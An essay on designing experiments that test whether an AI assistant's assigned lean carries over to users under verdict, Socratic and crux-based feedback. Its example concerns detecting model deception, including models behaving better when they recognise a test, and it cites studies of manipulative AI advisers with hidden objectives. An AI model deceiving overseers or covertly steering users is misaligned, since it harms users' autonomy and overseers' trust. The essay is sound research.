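To compare formats fairly, experimenters need an assistant that can express the same lean as a verdict, as questions or as cruxes. If the three versions also covered different points, nobody could tell whether the format or the subject matter had moved users. An invented case shows how to write the three versions.

A research team wants to find out whether a language model deceives its users, and it has the resources for only one six-month project. The team could study the model's internals, looking for patterns of activity that appear when it deceives someone, or test its behaviour in many situations where deception would benefit the model. Either choice is defensible. The team's leader has drafted a plan to study the internals, arguing that a model could learn to pass any test.

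The experimenters first collect considerations for each side of the choice. A real trial might need ten per side, but this example uses two. One reason to test behaviour is that six months may be too short to build a working method for reading internals. Another is that the team can't learn to recognise deception inside the model without examples of it, which behaviour tests could provide. The reasons to study internals are that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and that tests cover only the situations somebody thought of.

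### One lean, three replies

Suppose a coin flip assigns the assistant a lean toward behaviour testing. Verdict-style feedback on the leader's plan might read:

> I would choose behaviour testing. Six months may be too short to build a working method for reading the model's internals. And to recognise deception inside the model, you would first need examples of it, which behaviour tests could provide.

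Socratic feedback turns the same two considerations into questions:

> How confident are you that six months is long enough to build a working method for reading the model's internals? Where would you get the examples of deception you would need to recognise it inside the model?

Crux-based feedback presents them as a crux and an inconsistency:

> Your plan depends on building a working method for reading the model's internals within six months. You reject behaviour tests as unreliable, but you would need them to find the examples of deception that your method has to recognise.

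Each reply is 39 or 40 words long and raises the same two points in the same order, but only the verdict-style reply recommends a project.

If the coin had landed the other way, all three replies would have used the considerations that favour internals. The crux-based reply might have pointed out that the plan depends on models being able to recognise tests, and on tests missing situations that matter. These are cruxes too, but the leader has probably thought about them already and can defend them, so the conversation would tend to strengthen the plan.

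A balanced crux-based reply takes one consideration from each side:

> Your plan depends on building a working method for reading the model's internals within six months. The alternative, testing the model's behaviour, depends on the model not behaving better when it recognises a test.

A reply can give the same number of considerations for each side and still favour one. If most people find the deadline more worrying than the chance that the model recognises a test, this reply still leans toward behaviour testing. Experimenters can ask a separate group of people to rate how strongly each consideration bears on the choice, and then pair considerations with similar ratings. They should also randomise which side comes first.

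The balanced version is needed because people change their minds even when an assistant favours neither side. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* had 83 people discuss a topic with a chatbot and looked for changes of opinion in the conversation logs.

In this 2026 study, 31 percent of people with a balanced chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 59 percent of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them. Without the balanced group, disagreement might have seemed to explain the whole 59 percent. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 53 percentage points.

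### Matching everything except the form

Conversations with different kinds of feedback will differ in length, number of turns and subject matter unless experimenters control them. Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, had 41 university instructors discuss a teaching problem with two chatbots, one Socratic and one that offered suggestions and examples. Instructors had ten minutes with each and started from the same question. The Socratic chatbot wrote a median of 431 words per conversation, compared with 1,765 for the other. Instructors sent a median of ten messages to the Socratic chatbot and four to the other.

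The chatbots also ran on different models and ended up discussing different things. Nearly two-thirds of the content in the Socratic conversations concerned one theme, classroom practice, while the other chatbot covered a wider range. If the instructors had formed different opinions, any of these differences could have caused that.

*LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) matched its two kinds of feedback much more closely. Twenty graduate students wrote mathematical problems and revised them after feedback from GPT-4o. In both conditions, the model judged the problem by the same criteria, followed the same rule about which faults to address first, and gave two pieces of feedback in at most 100 words. The Socratic feedback was two questions, and the direct feedback was two rewritten versions of the student's problem.

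Experimenters could match the content more tightly by separating the choice of considerations from the wording. One call to the model would pick considerations from the pool according to the assigned lean. A second call would write the reply from only those considerations and the format, plus the conclusion for verdict-style feedback. In the other formats, the model could still infer the lean from the considerations when writing the reply, but it would have no instruction to promote a side.

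*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool of the same name that already divides the work in a similar way. The tool maps an essay's argument and checks each logical step, then either highlights the flaws with explanations or has a chatbot ask about them. Both versions use the same analysis, so a difference in their effects is less likely to come from one version finding better objections.

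Participants' expectations also need to match across conditions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a trial in which students revised essays with either a Socratic chatbot or an ordinary one. The researchers did not tell students that they were comparing two approaches, and they barred both chatbots from writing any part of the essay. But the Socratic chatbot also analysed each student's argument and tracked their progress, while the ordinary one produced each reply in a single step. Better results with the Socratic chatbot could therefore be due to more analysis rather than more questions.

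The two non-verdict formats also need a ban on indirect recommendations, not just on phrases like "I would choose". The assistant should not rank the projects, call one safer or end with a summary that favours one. Some users will ask what it thinks, so it needs a standard way to decline, such as "I can help you examine the choice, but I won't recommend a project."

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant for personal decisions whose written instructions allow only one question per turn, forbid combining two questions in one, and require objective wording. Under the one-question limit, the two questions in the Socratic sample would take two turns, so the verdict-style and crux-based assistants would have to spread their points over two turns as well. The same instructions also identify a particular part of the user's argument as lacking depth, so a question can follow every rule about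 wording and still be aimed at one side.

### Where matching has to stop

A question and a statement on the same topic convey different information. In the verdict-style sample, the AI suggests that six months may be too short, while in the Socratic sample it only asks about the timeline. A leader who knows little about such projects learns more from the statement. Experimenters could add the missing information to the question ("Such methods often take years, so how will you finish in six months?"), but that would be a claim phrased as a question.

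Assistants may combine new evidence with leading questions without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, when GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, the conversations in which it introduced new evidence were more likely to contain leading questions (a correlation of 0.35). A strict Socratic condition would therefore have to rule out this combination, which models sometimes use.

The choice of considerations is even harder to match, because it is part of the treatment. An assistant that gives a verdict would probably lead with its strongest arguments. One that asks questions might do better with points the user can't easily answer. One that names cruxes has to start from what the user believes, and no pool of considerations written in advance will cover every user's beliefs. Using the same considerations in all three formats removes some of what distinguishes them, but using different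 ones means the formats differ in content as well as form.

Experimenters could run one version with fixed considerations and another in which the assistant chooses them. If the lean gap under Socratic feedback were 6 points with fixed considerations and 15 points with free choice, the freedom to choose would account for the 9-point difference. The fixed version is more informative about the effect of wording, while the free-choice version is more informative about how people would experience the format in practice.

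### Confirming the format

Raters should read a sample of transcripts and classify the format of each without knowing the assigned lean. Their rules should catch near misses, such as a Socratic reply with a question that assumes its own answer. *The AI's Poker Face* suggests such judgments can be reasonably consistent. A second human coder using the same scheme for questions and other techniques agreed with the model's codes about 90 percent of the time on average.

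Users can also rate the feedback, though their impressions may not match the design. Sharmin and colleagues asked students how directly the feedback had shown them how to improve their problem. On a seven-point scale, the rewritten versions scored higher than the questions, as expected (5.30 versus 4.35), but even feedback made entirely of questions scored above the midpoint. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) examined AI guidance in conversations about disability. More than half of the people who received neutral guidance described it as directive, usually because it was repetitive or did not fit the conversation.

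Crux-based feedback needs a further check, because an assistant can call something a crux when it is only an objection. The experimenters can ask the leader, "If you learned that six months was not enough, would you switch projects?" If the answer is no, the deadline was not a crux for that leader. The question might influence the leader's decision, so the experimenters should ask it after the final choice.

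### Can a reader guess the lean?

To measure leakage, experimenters show the assistant's messages to readers who don't know how the coin landed, and ask which project the assistant favours. The readers should not see the user's replies, because a user who finishes by praising behaviour tests could reveal the assistant's preference even if the assistant's own words did not.

Readers must choose one of the two projects even if they are unsure. A fair coin assigned the leans, so guessing blindly would be right about 50 percent of the time. Anything reliably above that is leakage, which can be put on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means that readers are always right:

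leakage = 2 × share of correct guesses − 1

Suppose 200 readers each make one guess about a different transcript, and 130 guess correctly. Their accuracy is 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 58 to 72 percent, and the leakage score is 0.30. A score clearly below zero would mean that readers detected the lean but interpreted it backwards.

The verdict-style transcripts are a check on the method. Readers should identify their lean almost every time, and if they can't, the assistant probably didn't stick to that lean. Balanced transcripts should score close to zero. The Socratic sample above would probably reveal a good deal of its lean, since both its questions are about weak points of studying internals.

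A low score from human readers does not prove that the feedback was neutral, because software might find patterns that people miss. If a classifier trained on other transcripts identified the lean 90 percent of the time and human readers identified it only 55 percent of the time, the feedback would contain a consistent lean that people rarely noticed.

After recording users' final choice, experimenters should also ask them which project they think the assistant favours. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers asked people straight after a conversation whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. Most answered correctly, but those whose chatbot disagreed were less likely to recognise its position, perhaps because it was respectful. Users asked which project the assistant favours would be less likely to confuse its manner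 with its lean. Asking how persuasive the assistant was would be a poor substitute, because people in *The AI's Poker Face* found it about equally persuasive in all three conversation groups, even though the shifts in opinion differed.

### Leakage as a route of influence

Leakage is a fault if the assistant breaks the format, for instance by calling one project "the safer option". But it can also be one way the format influences people, since users who guess the assistant's view may defer to it.

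Noticing a lean could also make people resist it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which a chatbot argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot shifted views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its aim.

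This result does not show how people respond when they only guess which way an AI leans. The chatbot argued openly, and its introduction described it as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so people in every group could tell which side it was on. The disclosure also told people about the chatbot's intent, its method and the concealment, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effects of the three. The warnings in the autocomplete experiments and the disclosure of the bank's interest in the fund experiment made no measurable difference. A leader who only suspects that a Socratic assistant has a preference knows less than the people who read the chatbot's instructions, and might defer to that preference, resist it or ignore it.

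Leakage therefore affects how to interpret a lean gap. If users move toward the lean but readers can't identify it, the selection of considerations may have influenced users without revealing a preference. If readers identify it easily, some of the movement may come from deference to a view users had guessed. In that case, a small gap could also mean that some users deferred while others resisted.

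Some leakage should remain, because the assistant expresses its lean by selecting considerations from one side. To separate this intended leakage from mistakes, experimenters can ask readers to mark the words that prompted their guess. Experimenters should rewrite the feedback if readers mark a phrase such as "the safer option", but the treatment is working as designed if they mark the subjects of the questions.

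### What earlier comparisons measured

Earlier studies have compared questions with answers, but without randomly assigning the assistant a conclusion to favour. In the fact-checking study by Sabouri and colleagues, people who asked for advice changed their answers 79.8 percent of the time after direct statements of the key evidence and 62.8 percent after Socratic questions. The 17-point difference may not be a measure of the extra influence of a direct answer.

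What counted as a change is unclear, however. Participants rated each claim as true or false and also said how sure they were, and they could revise both ratings. For direct statements, changes toward the truth exceeded changes away from it by 55.8 percent of all changes. If only switches between true and false counted, the share of first answers that went from wrong to right would be:

0.798 × (1 + 0.558) / 2 ≈ 0.62

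If only switches between answers counted as changes, at least 62 percent of first answers must have been wrong, but across all the claims only about 44 percent were. The claims with direct statements may have been harder, or people may have asked for advice mostly when they were wrong. A simpler explanation is that changes in confidence counted too. Sabouri and colleagues also say that their measure of direction captures the shift and not whether the final answer was correct. With only two possible answers, that distinction makes sense only if a shift can be less than a switch. Someone who became more confident in the same answer may therefore have been counted as changing it.

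Each style also had its own claims, so the styles differed in more than form. One claim was that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS. The key evidence was that Knight co-founded Nike, but the Socratic advice was only a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected, which is little help to someone who doesn't know the answer. Participants also learned after each claim whether they had been right, so they could come to distrust an adviser whose questions had not helped.

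One of the other styles was closer to an assistant that favors one answer, because it was meant to mislead people. For the claim that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, participants read that the production company worked there and were asked whether the series wouldn't use a set there. Accuracy should have fallen if such advice had moved people toward the wrong answer, but it rose modestly. Some participants noticed the attempt to confuse them. In addition, most of the 40 claims were false, so advice that made people more suspicious in general could have raised accuracy without helping them judge individual claims.

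In an earlier experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. They were better at spotting flawed logic when an AI turned relevant information into questions than when they received explanations from an always-correct system or no feedback at all. The task may explain why questions helped here and not in the fact-checking study. People can often find a logical flaw by examining the statement itself, but they need outside knowledge to check a fact such as who founded ASICS.

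This gain in accuracy doesn't measure conclusion transfer, because judging an argument's logic differs from judging its conclusion. Someone can reject a bad argument for a policy and still support the policy.

Sharmin and colleagues measured the quality of revised work. Students' problems improved by an average of 1.95 points on a scale from 0 to 8 after direct feedback and by 0.72 after questions. Raters did not know which feedback each student had received. But direct feedback consisted of finished alternatives that students could copy or adapt, so some of the improvement may have been the model's own work. The 2023 writing experiment had the same limitation, because the posts contained some of the assistant's wording. Sharmin and colleagues also could not measure whether students adopted an opinion, because the task did not involve one.

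Other comparisons recorded users' experiences. Of the 41 instructors in the study by Chen and colleagues, 21 preferred the chatbot that gave suggestions and 13 preferred the Socratic one, yet 18 credited the Socratic chatbot with what they had learned and 13 credited the other. The Critical Inker pilot had only seven participants, of whom three saw highlighted flaws and four talked to a Socratic chatbot. One of those four said it "let me think for myself", but users can sincerely say this even when the assistant has chosen what they should think about.

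Critical Inker's chatbot steers each conversation toward a flaw the tool has already identified, and the tool adds a revision note only once the writer has put that flaw into words. In a test on 100 pairs of sentences, the tool's judgments of logical validity were 87 percent accurate, so it may sometimes lead writers toward a flaw that isn't there. Experimenters could adapt it to measure conclusion transfer by randomly choosing whether it examines the arguments for or against the essay's main claim. They would need to ask writers what they believe about the subject, as well as what they think of the tool.

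## Scoring movement toward the assistant's view

In the research team example, the team has to choose between studying a model's internals and testing its behaviour. After the feedback, each user marks a position on a scale from 0 (certain that the team should study internals) to 100 (certain that it should test behaviour).

A scale captures changes that a choice between the projects would miss. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans rate claims on a similar scale before and after reading an AI's response. In 21 percent of cases, people switched to the AI's side. In another 38 percent, they moved toward it without switching, becoming either surer of a view they shared with the AI or less sure of one they didn't.

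### The lean gap and the retained share

Researchers calculate the lean gap separately for each format:

lean gap = mean final position under lean A − mean final position under lean B

Here lean A favours behaviour testing and lean B favours internals. A positive gap means that users finished closer to the project their assistant favoured. The retained share compares a non-verdict format with verdict-style feedback:

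retained share = lean gap under the non-verdict format / lean gap under verdict-style feedback

The table shows invented results, with equal numbers of users under each lean.

| Format | Mean under lean A | Mean under lean B | Overall average | Lean gap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-style | 62 | 42 | 52 | 20 | – |
| Socratic | 54 | 46 | 50 | 8 | 40% |
| Crux-based | 55 | 49 | 52 | 6 | 30% |

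The overall averages don't show this difference. Verdict-style and crux-based feedback both average 52, but the coin flip made a difference of 20 points under verdict-style feedback and 6 points under crux-based feedback.

The average size of people's changes can also hide a lean toward the assistant's view, because it ignores direction. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot designed to ask neutral, reflective questions, some reflected alone in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. By the end, people in the three conditions had moved by an average of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points, respectively, on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

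The size of a change doesn't show its direction. If half the people in one condition rose by 0.8 points and half fell by 0.8, while everyone in another condition rose by 0.8, both conditions would score 0.8. Li and colleagues also found that the direction of change did not differ between conditions, which is better evidence. But the group discussion may have weakened any influence the chatbot had, and the chatbot had no assigned lean against which to measure movement.

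The retained share is a ratio, so it is only as reliable as the verdict-style gap in its denominator. Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a similar ratio in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They warned some people that AI can be prompted to persuade, then divided the warning's effect by the opinion change among people who saw none. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut persuasion by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 60 percent).

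Suppose each gap in the invented trial has a standard error of 3 points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Orchinik and Rand used an approximation called the delta method, which here combines the uncertainty in both gaps:

standard error of the Socratic share ≈ √(3² + (0.4 × 3)²) / 20 ≈ 0.16

The Socratic share of 40 percent would then have an interval from about 8 to 72 percent, and the crux-based share of 30 percent an interval from about −1 to 61 percent. Such a trial would show that both formats transfer less than a verdict, but not which of the two transfers less. If the verdict-style gap were close to zero, the shares would be meaningless, so researchers should always report the gaps too.

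### The same comparison as a regression

A regression estimates all three gaps at once, and it makes them more precise by taking account of where users started:

final = a + b × lean + c₁ × Socratic + c₂ × crux + d₁ × (lean × Socratic) + d₂ × (lean × crux) + e × initial + error

Lean is +½ for lean A and −½ for lean B. "Socratic" and "crux" equal 1 for users who received that format and 0 for everyone else, which makes verdict-style feedback the reference. "Initial" is the user's starting position minus the average starting position. If all the groups started at the same average, the invented results would give these values:

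- **a = 52** is the average final position under verdict-style feedback.
- **b = 20** is the lean gap under verdict-style feedback.
- **c₁ = −2 and c₂ = 0** are the differences between the overall average in each non-verdict format and the verdict-style average.
- **d₁ = −12 and d₂ = −14** show how much smaller the lean gap is in each non-verdict format. Adding them to b gives the gaps of 8 and 6.
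- **e** is the average difference in final position between two users with the same format and lean who started one point apart.
- **error** is whatever else makes an individual's answer differ from the prediction.

The *d* terms show whether the format changes the lean's influence. The *c* terms can't show this, because they only compare overall averages.

The initial position matters because chance can leave the groups uneven. Suppose the true Socratic gap is 8 points and e is 0.7, but users with lean A started 4 points higher than users with lean B. Their final positions would differ by 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 10.8 points. Subtracting each user's initial position from their final one overcorrects, giving 10.8 − 4 = 6.8. The regression removes only the 2.8 points due to the uneven start, leaving the true gap of 8. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton,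 2019) shows that simple subtraction matches the regression only when e equals 1, which is rare in practice.

### Why "how much closer" misleads

A more obvious measure is how much closer each user came to the assistant's view. Studies of advice often use a version called weight of advice, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives as:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

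A user who starts at 30, receives advice of 70 and finishes at 40 has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the advice, and scores 0.25. But this ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the user's first answer. A user who receives the same advice but starts at 69 and finishes at 72 scores 3. The average for these two users is above 1.6, which misleadingly suggests that they typically moved well past the advice. Feedback without a verdict also gives no explicit advice to put into the formula.

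Using plain distance instead of a ratio avoids the instability but not regression to the mean. An unusually high or low answer tends to be followed by a less extreme one, because answers partly reflect temporary influences such as a passing mood or a careless click. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with an extremely high midterm score, who tends to get a less extreme score on the final exam without having become less able.

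Suppose 100 users have no settled view about the two projects. Each time anyone asks, a random half of them answer 30 and the other half answer 70. They all talk to an assistant whose view is 70 and which has no influence on them.

| Initial answer | Users | Average final answer | Average change in distance from the assistant's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 20 points closer |
| 70 | 50 | 50 | 20 points further away |
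| All users | 100 | 50 | None |

A researcher who studied only the users who disagreed with the assistant would report a 20-point pull that doesn't exist. The restriction may seem reasonable because these are the users the assistant could win over.

An experiment can create the same selection by having the AI argue against whatever people already think. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI did this for everyone who started below 40 or above 60 on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved 8.4 points in the AI's direction, but Orchinik and Rand caution that this is not a clean estimate of persuasion, because some of the movement may be regression to the mean. Regression to the mean affects people with and without a warning equally, so it doesn't bias their estimate of the warning's effect.

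Users who already agree with the assistant have little or no room to move closer to its view. Suppose a user starts at 70, the same position as the assistant, and would have drifted to 55 after an hour alone. The assistant's questions about the weak points of studying internals keep the user at 70. The distance hasn't changed, so the user scores zero, although the assistant made a difference of 15 points. If the questions had pushed the user up to 85, the score would show a move of 15 points away from the assistant's view.

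In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who thought the AI agreed with them moved about 25 points less toward its stance than people who thought it disagreed, after adjusting for the strength of their initial belief and several other factors. At least some of this difference probably comes from regression to the mean and from the fact that people who already agreed with the AI had little room to move closer to its stance, so the result doesn't show that AI is far better at persuading opponents than supporters.

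The lean gap avoids these problems because it compares final positions under opposite leans. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so it cancels out. The user whom the assistant kept at 70 correctly raises the average under lean A. But the lean gap is still limited by the ends of the scale. If most users start at 95, an assistant that favours behaviour testing can raise them by 5 points at most, so researchers should choose questions on which people start well away from both ends.

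A score based on individual movement can also work if the assistant's side is random. Wu and colleagues calculated one, with the AI's stance as 1 or −1:

belief shift = stance × (final − initial)

On matters of opinion, the AI supported and opposed participants' initial views equally often, so regression to the mean should cancel out. Participants moved an average of 10.9 points toward the AI's view. If each stance moved people about 11 points toward it, the lean gap between opposite stances was about 22 points. On factual claims, the average shift was 15.4 points, but the AI always gave the correct answer, so there is no opposite lean for comparison.

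### When users misread the assistant's stance

Wu and colleagues also asked participants which side each response had taken. Participants got this wrong 9.8 percent of the time, even though the responses argued for a side or answered a factual question directly. When the researchers scored movement against the AI's actual stance, participants moved away from it in 19.3 percent of cases. Scoring against the stance participants perceived lowered the figure to 12.2 percent, apparently because some people who moved away from the AI's view thought they were moving toward it.

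The main analysis should score users against the assistant's assigned lean, even if they perceived a different one. Perceived stance isn't randomly assigned, and users may infer it from their own change of mind. Someone who finishes a Socratic conversation in favour of behaviour testing may assume that the assistant was leading them there all along. Scoring by perceived stance would then count any change of mind as movement toward the assistant's view.

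Perceived stance can still help explain a small gap. If users who understood the assistant had a lean gap of 25 points, and the 10 percent who misread it moved as far the other way, the overall gap would be 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 25 = 20 points. Misreadings are probably more common when the assistant never states a view, but they may matter less, since its questions can influence users who never guess its lean.

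### Supporting a claim of no transfer

A Socratic lean gap that is not significantly different from zero may only mean that the trial was too small to detect one. Researchers often overlook this possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Li and colleagues' argument has the same weakness, because it relies on similar amounts of opinion change and they did not test whether the amounts were close enough to rule out steering that mattered.

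An equivalence test can show that a gap is too small to matter, although no trial can show that it is exactly zero. Before collecting data, researchers set a bound, the largest gap they would consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the bound and the other to rule out an equally large gap in the opposite direction. At the usual 5 percent error rate, both tests succeed when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the bound and its negative. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error on its own side.

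Suppose the bound is 3 points. The table shows what researchers could conclude from four possible results for Socratic feedback.

| Lean gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1 to 12.9 | 2.1 to 13.9 | Transfer large enough to matter |
| 2 | −2.9 to 6.9 | −3.9 to 7.9 | Undecided |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.9 to 2.9 | No transfer large enough to matter |
| 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.6 | 0.2 to 2.8 | Some transfer, but too little to matter |

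The 2-point gap is the one researchers are most likely to misreport as "no effect", but its 90 percent interval extends to nearly 7 points, about a third of the verdict-style gap in the invented trial.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to show that labelling a chatbot as AI made little difference to its persuasiveness. They had set bounds of 3.7 points in either direction on a 100-point scale. The estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the bounds.

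Lakens notes that researchers who care about only one direction can test against the upper bound alone. This is enough to support a claim of no transfer. To claim that the lean had no meaningful effect in either direction, they must also test against the lower bound, because a clearly negative gap would mean users had reacted against the lean.

The hardest part is choosing the bound. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends justifying it on practical grounds before seeing the data, but this is hard to do. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) used 0.15 standard deviations as its smallest effect of interest, equivalent to a 25 percent cut in persuasion, and acknowledges that this number has no scientific justification.

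When there is no better basis for choosing the bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect reliably. That is a poor rule for showing that an assistant is harmless, because the smallest studies would get the widest bounds. With 100 people per group, the bound would be about 0.41 standard deviations, so a format could pass the test even if its true effect were 0.36, the same as that of the openly persuasive conversation in the eight-week field experiment.

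A better basis for the bound is the number of decisions that would depend on the coin flip assigning the assistant's lean. If final positions follow a bell curve centred near 50 with a standard deviation of 20, each point of lean gap moves about 2 percent of users across the midpoint. A 3-point gap would therefore mean about 6 users in 100 prefer a different project because of the assistant's lean. Researchers who think that is too many should set a smaller bound, which will require more participants.

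### Other outcomes worth recording

The researchers should preregister the lean gap as their main outcome. If they tested five independent outcomes at the 5 percent level and the lean affected none of them, they would still have about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one significant result.

A user can keep the same position but become less confident in it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that when an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views, the conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. Researchers should ask about confidence separately from position, before and after the feedback. Among users who began in favour of internals, they can then compare confidence between those whose assistant leaned the same way and those whose assistant leaned the other way. If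 confidence falls equally in both cases, the format makes people less sure without favouring a side.

**Adoption of the assistant's reasons.** Users should explain their final choice in their own words, and raters who don't know which way the assistant leaned should mark which of the prepared considerations appear. Most analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but some might have thought of those arguments anyway. Comparing users across leans accounts for this. If 45 percent of users mention the six-month deadline when the assistant raised it, and 25 percent mention it when the assistant leaned the other way, about 20 percentage points come from what the assistant chose to raise. A user can also adopt a reason without adopting the assistant's conclusion, for example by accepting that the deadline is a problem and still choosing internals.

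**Spread of positions.** Users' positions may become more alike, as they did when users chatted with the ordinary assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Li and colleagues measured spread as the distance between the most extreme opinions in each group of three. During the discussion, that distance shrank by 0.56 points in groups that had used the reflective chatbot and by 0.37 in groups that had watched the video.

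In a trial with assigned leans, researchers should measure the spread of opinions separately under each lean. Suppose the standard deviation is 18 points under either lean. Pooling the two verdict-style groups, whose averages are 20 points apart, raises the standard deviation to about 20.6. Verdict-style feedback would then seem to make opinions more diverse, but only because the experimenters gave the assistant two opposite leans. A single model that leaned the same way with everyone would not produce that extra spread.

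The researchers should ask for users' positions again some weeks later, without the assistant, and calculate the lean gap in the same way. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reported a fall in confidence that lasted up to 21 days. The gap may also fade at different rates in different formats. If the verdict-style gap fell from 20 points to 8 while the Socratic gap fell only from 8 to 6, the retained share (the Socratic gap as a percentage of the verdict-style gap) would rise from 40 to 75 percent. This could happen if people hold on to reasons they worked out for themselves.

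Differences can also disappear within a single session. Right after the reflection stage, people who used Li and colleagues' chatbot had changed their positions by 0.42 points on average, compared with 0.24 for people who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, the video group had caught up.

**Ratings of the assistant.** Users' ratings of the assistant are worth recording, but they can't replace any of these measures. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a neutral adviser with advisers that had hidden objectives. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42 percent of cases with one of the manipulative advisers and 13 percent with the neutral one. Yet 86 percent of participants found that manipulative adviser helpful, and 87 percent found the neutral one helpful.

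Sabour and colleagues coded the written answers themselves, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Only 8 percent of participants with the manipulative adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although nobody had asked them about one directly. The researchers could detect the influence because they had recorded participants' preferences before and after the conversation and had a neutral adviser for comparison.

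## Differences that can be mistaken for influence

A lean gap shows that the assistant's side affected users' final positions, but not how. Two formats can also have different gaps for reasons that have little to do with verdicts, questions or cruxes. One format may give users more information, keep them in the conversation longer, cause more of them to quit or make the assistant's side easier to guess.

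### Learning something true

In the earlier example, a research team is choosing between studying a model's internals and testing its behaviour. The leader reads that six months may be too short to build a method for reading internals, confirms this with colleagues and switches to behaviour testing. The lean gap counts this switch the same way as one made to please the assistant.

Because a coin flip determined the assistant's side, that side caused any difference in final positions beyond chance. This doesn't show whether the leaders moved because the reasons were good.

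When an AI argues openly, the information it gives probably explains much of the movement. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, by about 2 points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, but even people with low trust moved by nearly 11 points.

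A question conveys less information than a statement on the same subject, so a smaller Socratic gap may mean only that users learned less from the questions, not that the questions steered users less.

One way to separate the two is to ask questions with known answers and choose at random whether the assistant argues for the right answer. People who respond to good reasons should follow the assistant more often when it is right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a two-option quiz. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct option, 88.6 percent of answers were correct. When it argued for the wrong option, 45.7 percent were wrong and 54.3 percent were correct. The lean gap was therefore 34.3 percentage points (88.6 minus 54.3).

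The difference between 88.6 and 45.7 doesn't prove that people recognise good arguments, because many would have known the answer anyway. Liu and colleagues included a group who took the quiz alone, which makes it possible to correct for this. If that group had answered 70 percent of questions correctly, for example, the honest assistant would have raised accuracy by about 19 points and the dishonest one would have lowered it by about 16, so the honest assistant's effect would have been only slightly larger.

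*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions on which people initially had little confidence. In the first experiment, students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. In the last conversation, the model always argued against an answer the student had been unsure of. It persuaded students 76 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 82 percent when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident. However, the model was allowed to invent facts, so its false arguments may have looked as well supported as its true ones. An assistant limited to true statements might have more trouble defending a wrong answer.

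Research plans and budgets rarely have known answers that experimenters can check leaders' views against, but an evenly balanced question allows a different check. If the considerations on each side are equally strong, leaders who weighed all of them should reach the same view on average, whichever way the coin landed. A lean gap then means that some leaders reached a view that the full set of reasons would not have led them to, though they did not necessarily reason badly. Someone who hears two true points against studying internals and none in favour should become less keen on it, unless they suspect that the assistant picked the points to suit its side.

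Experimenters can also give users the same facts beforehand. A random half of the users in each format would read a sheet with every consideration on both sides, and the other half would go straight to the assistant. These are invented results, in points on a 100-point scale:

| | Verdict-style gap | Socratic gap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fact sheet | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Fact sheet first | 9 | 6 | 67% |

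The sheet reduces the verdict-style gap by 11 points but the Socratic gap by only 2. Much of the apparent advantage of questions arose because they gave users less information.

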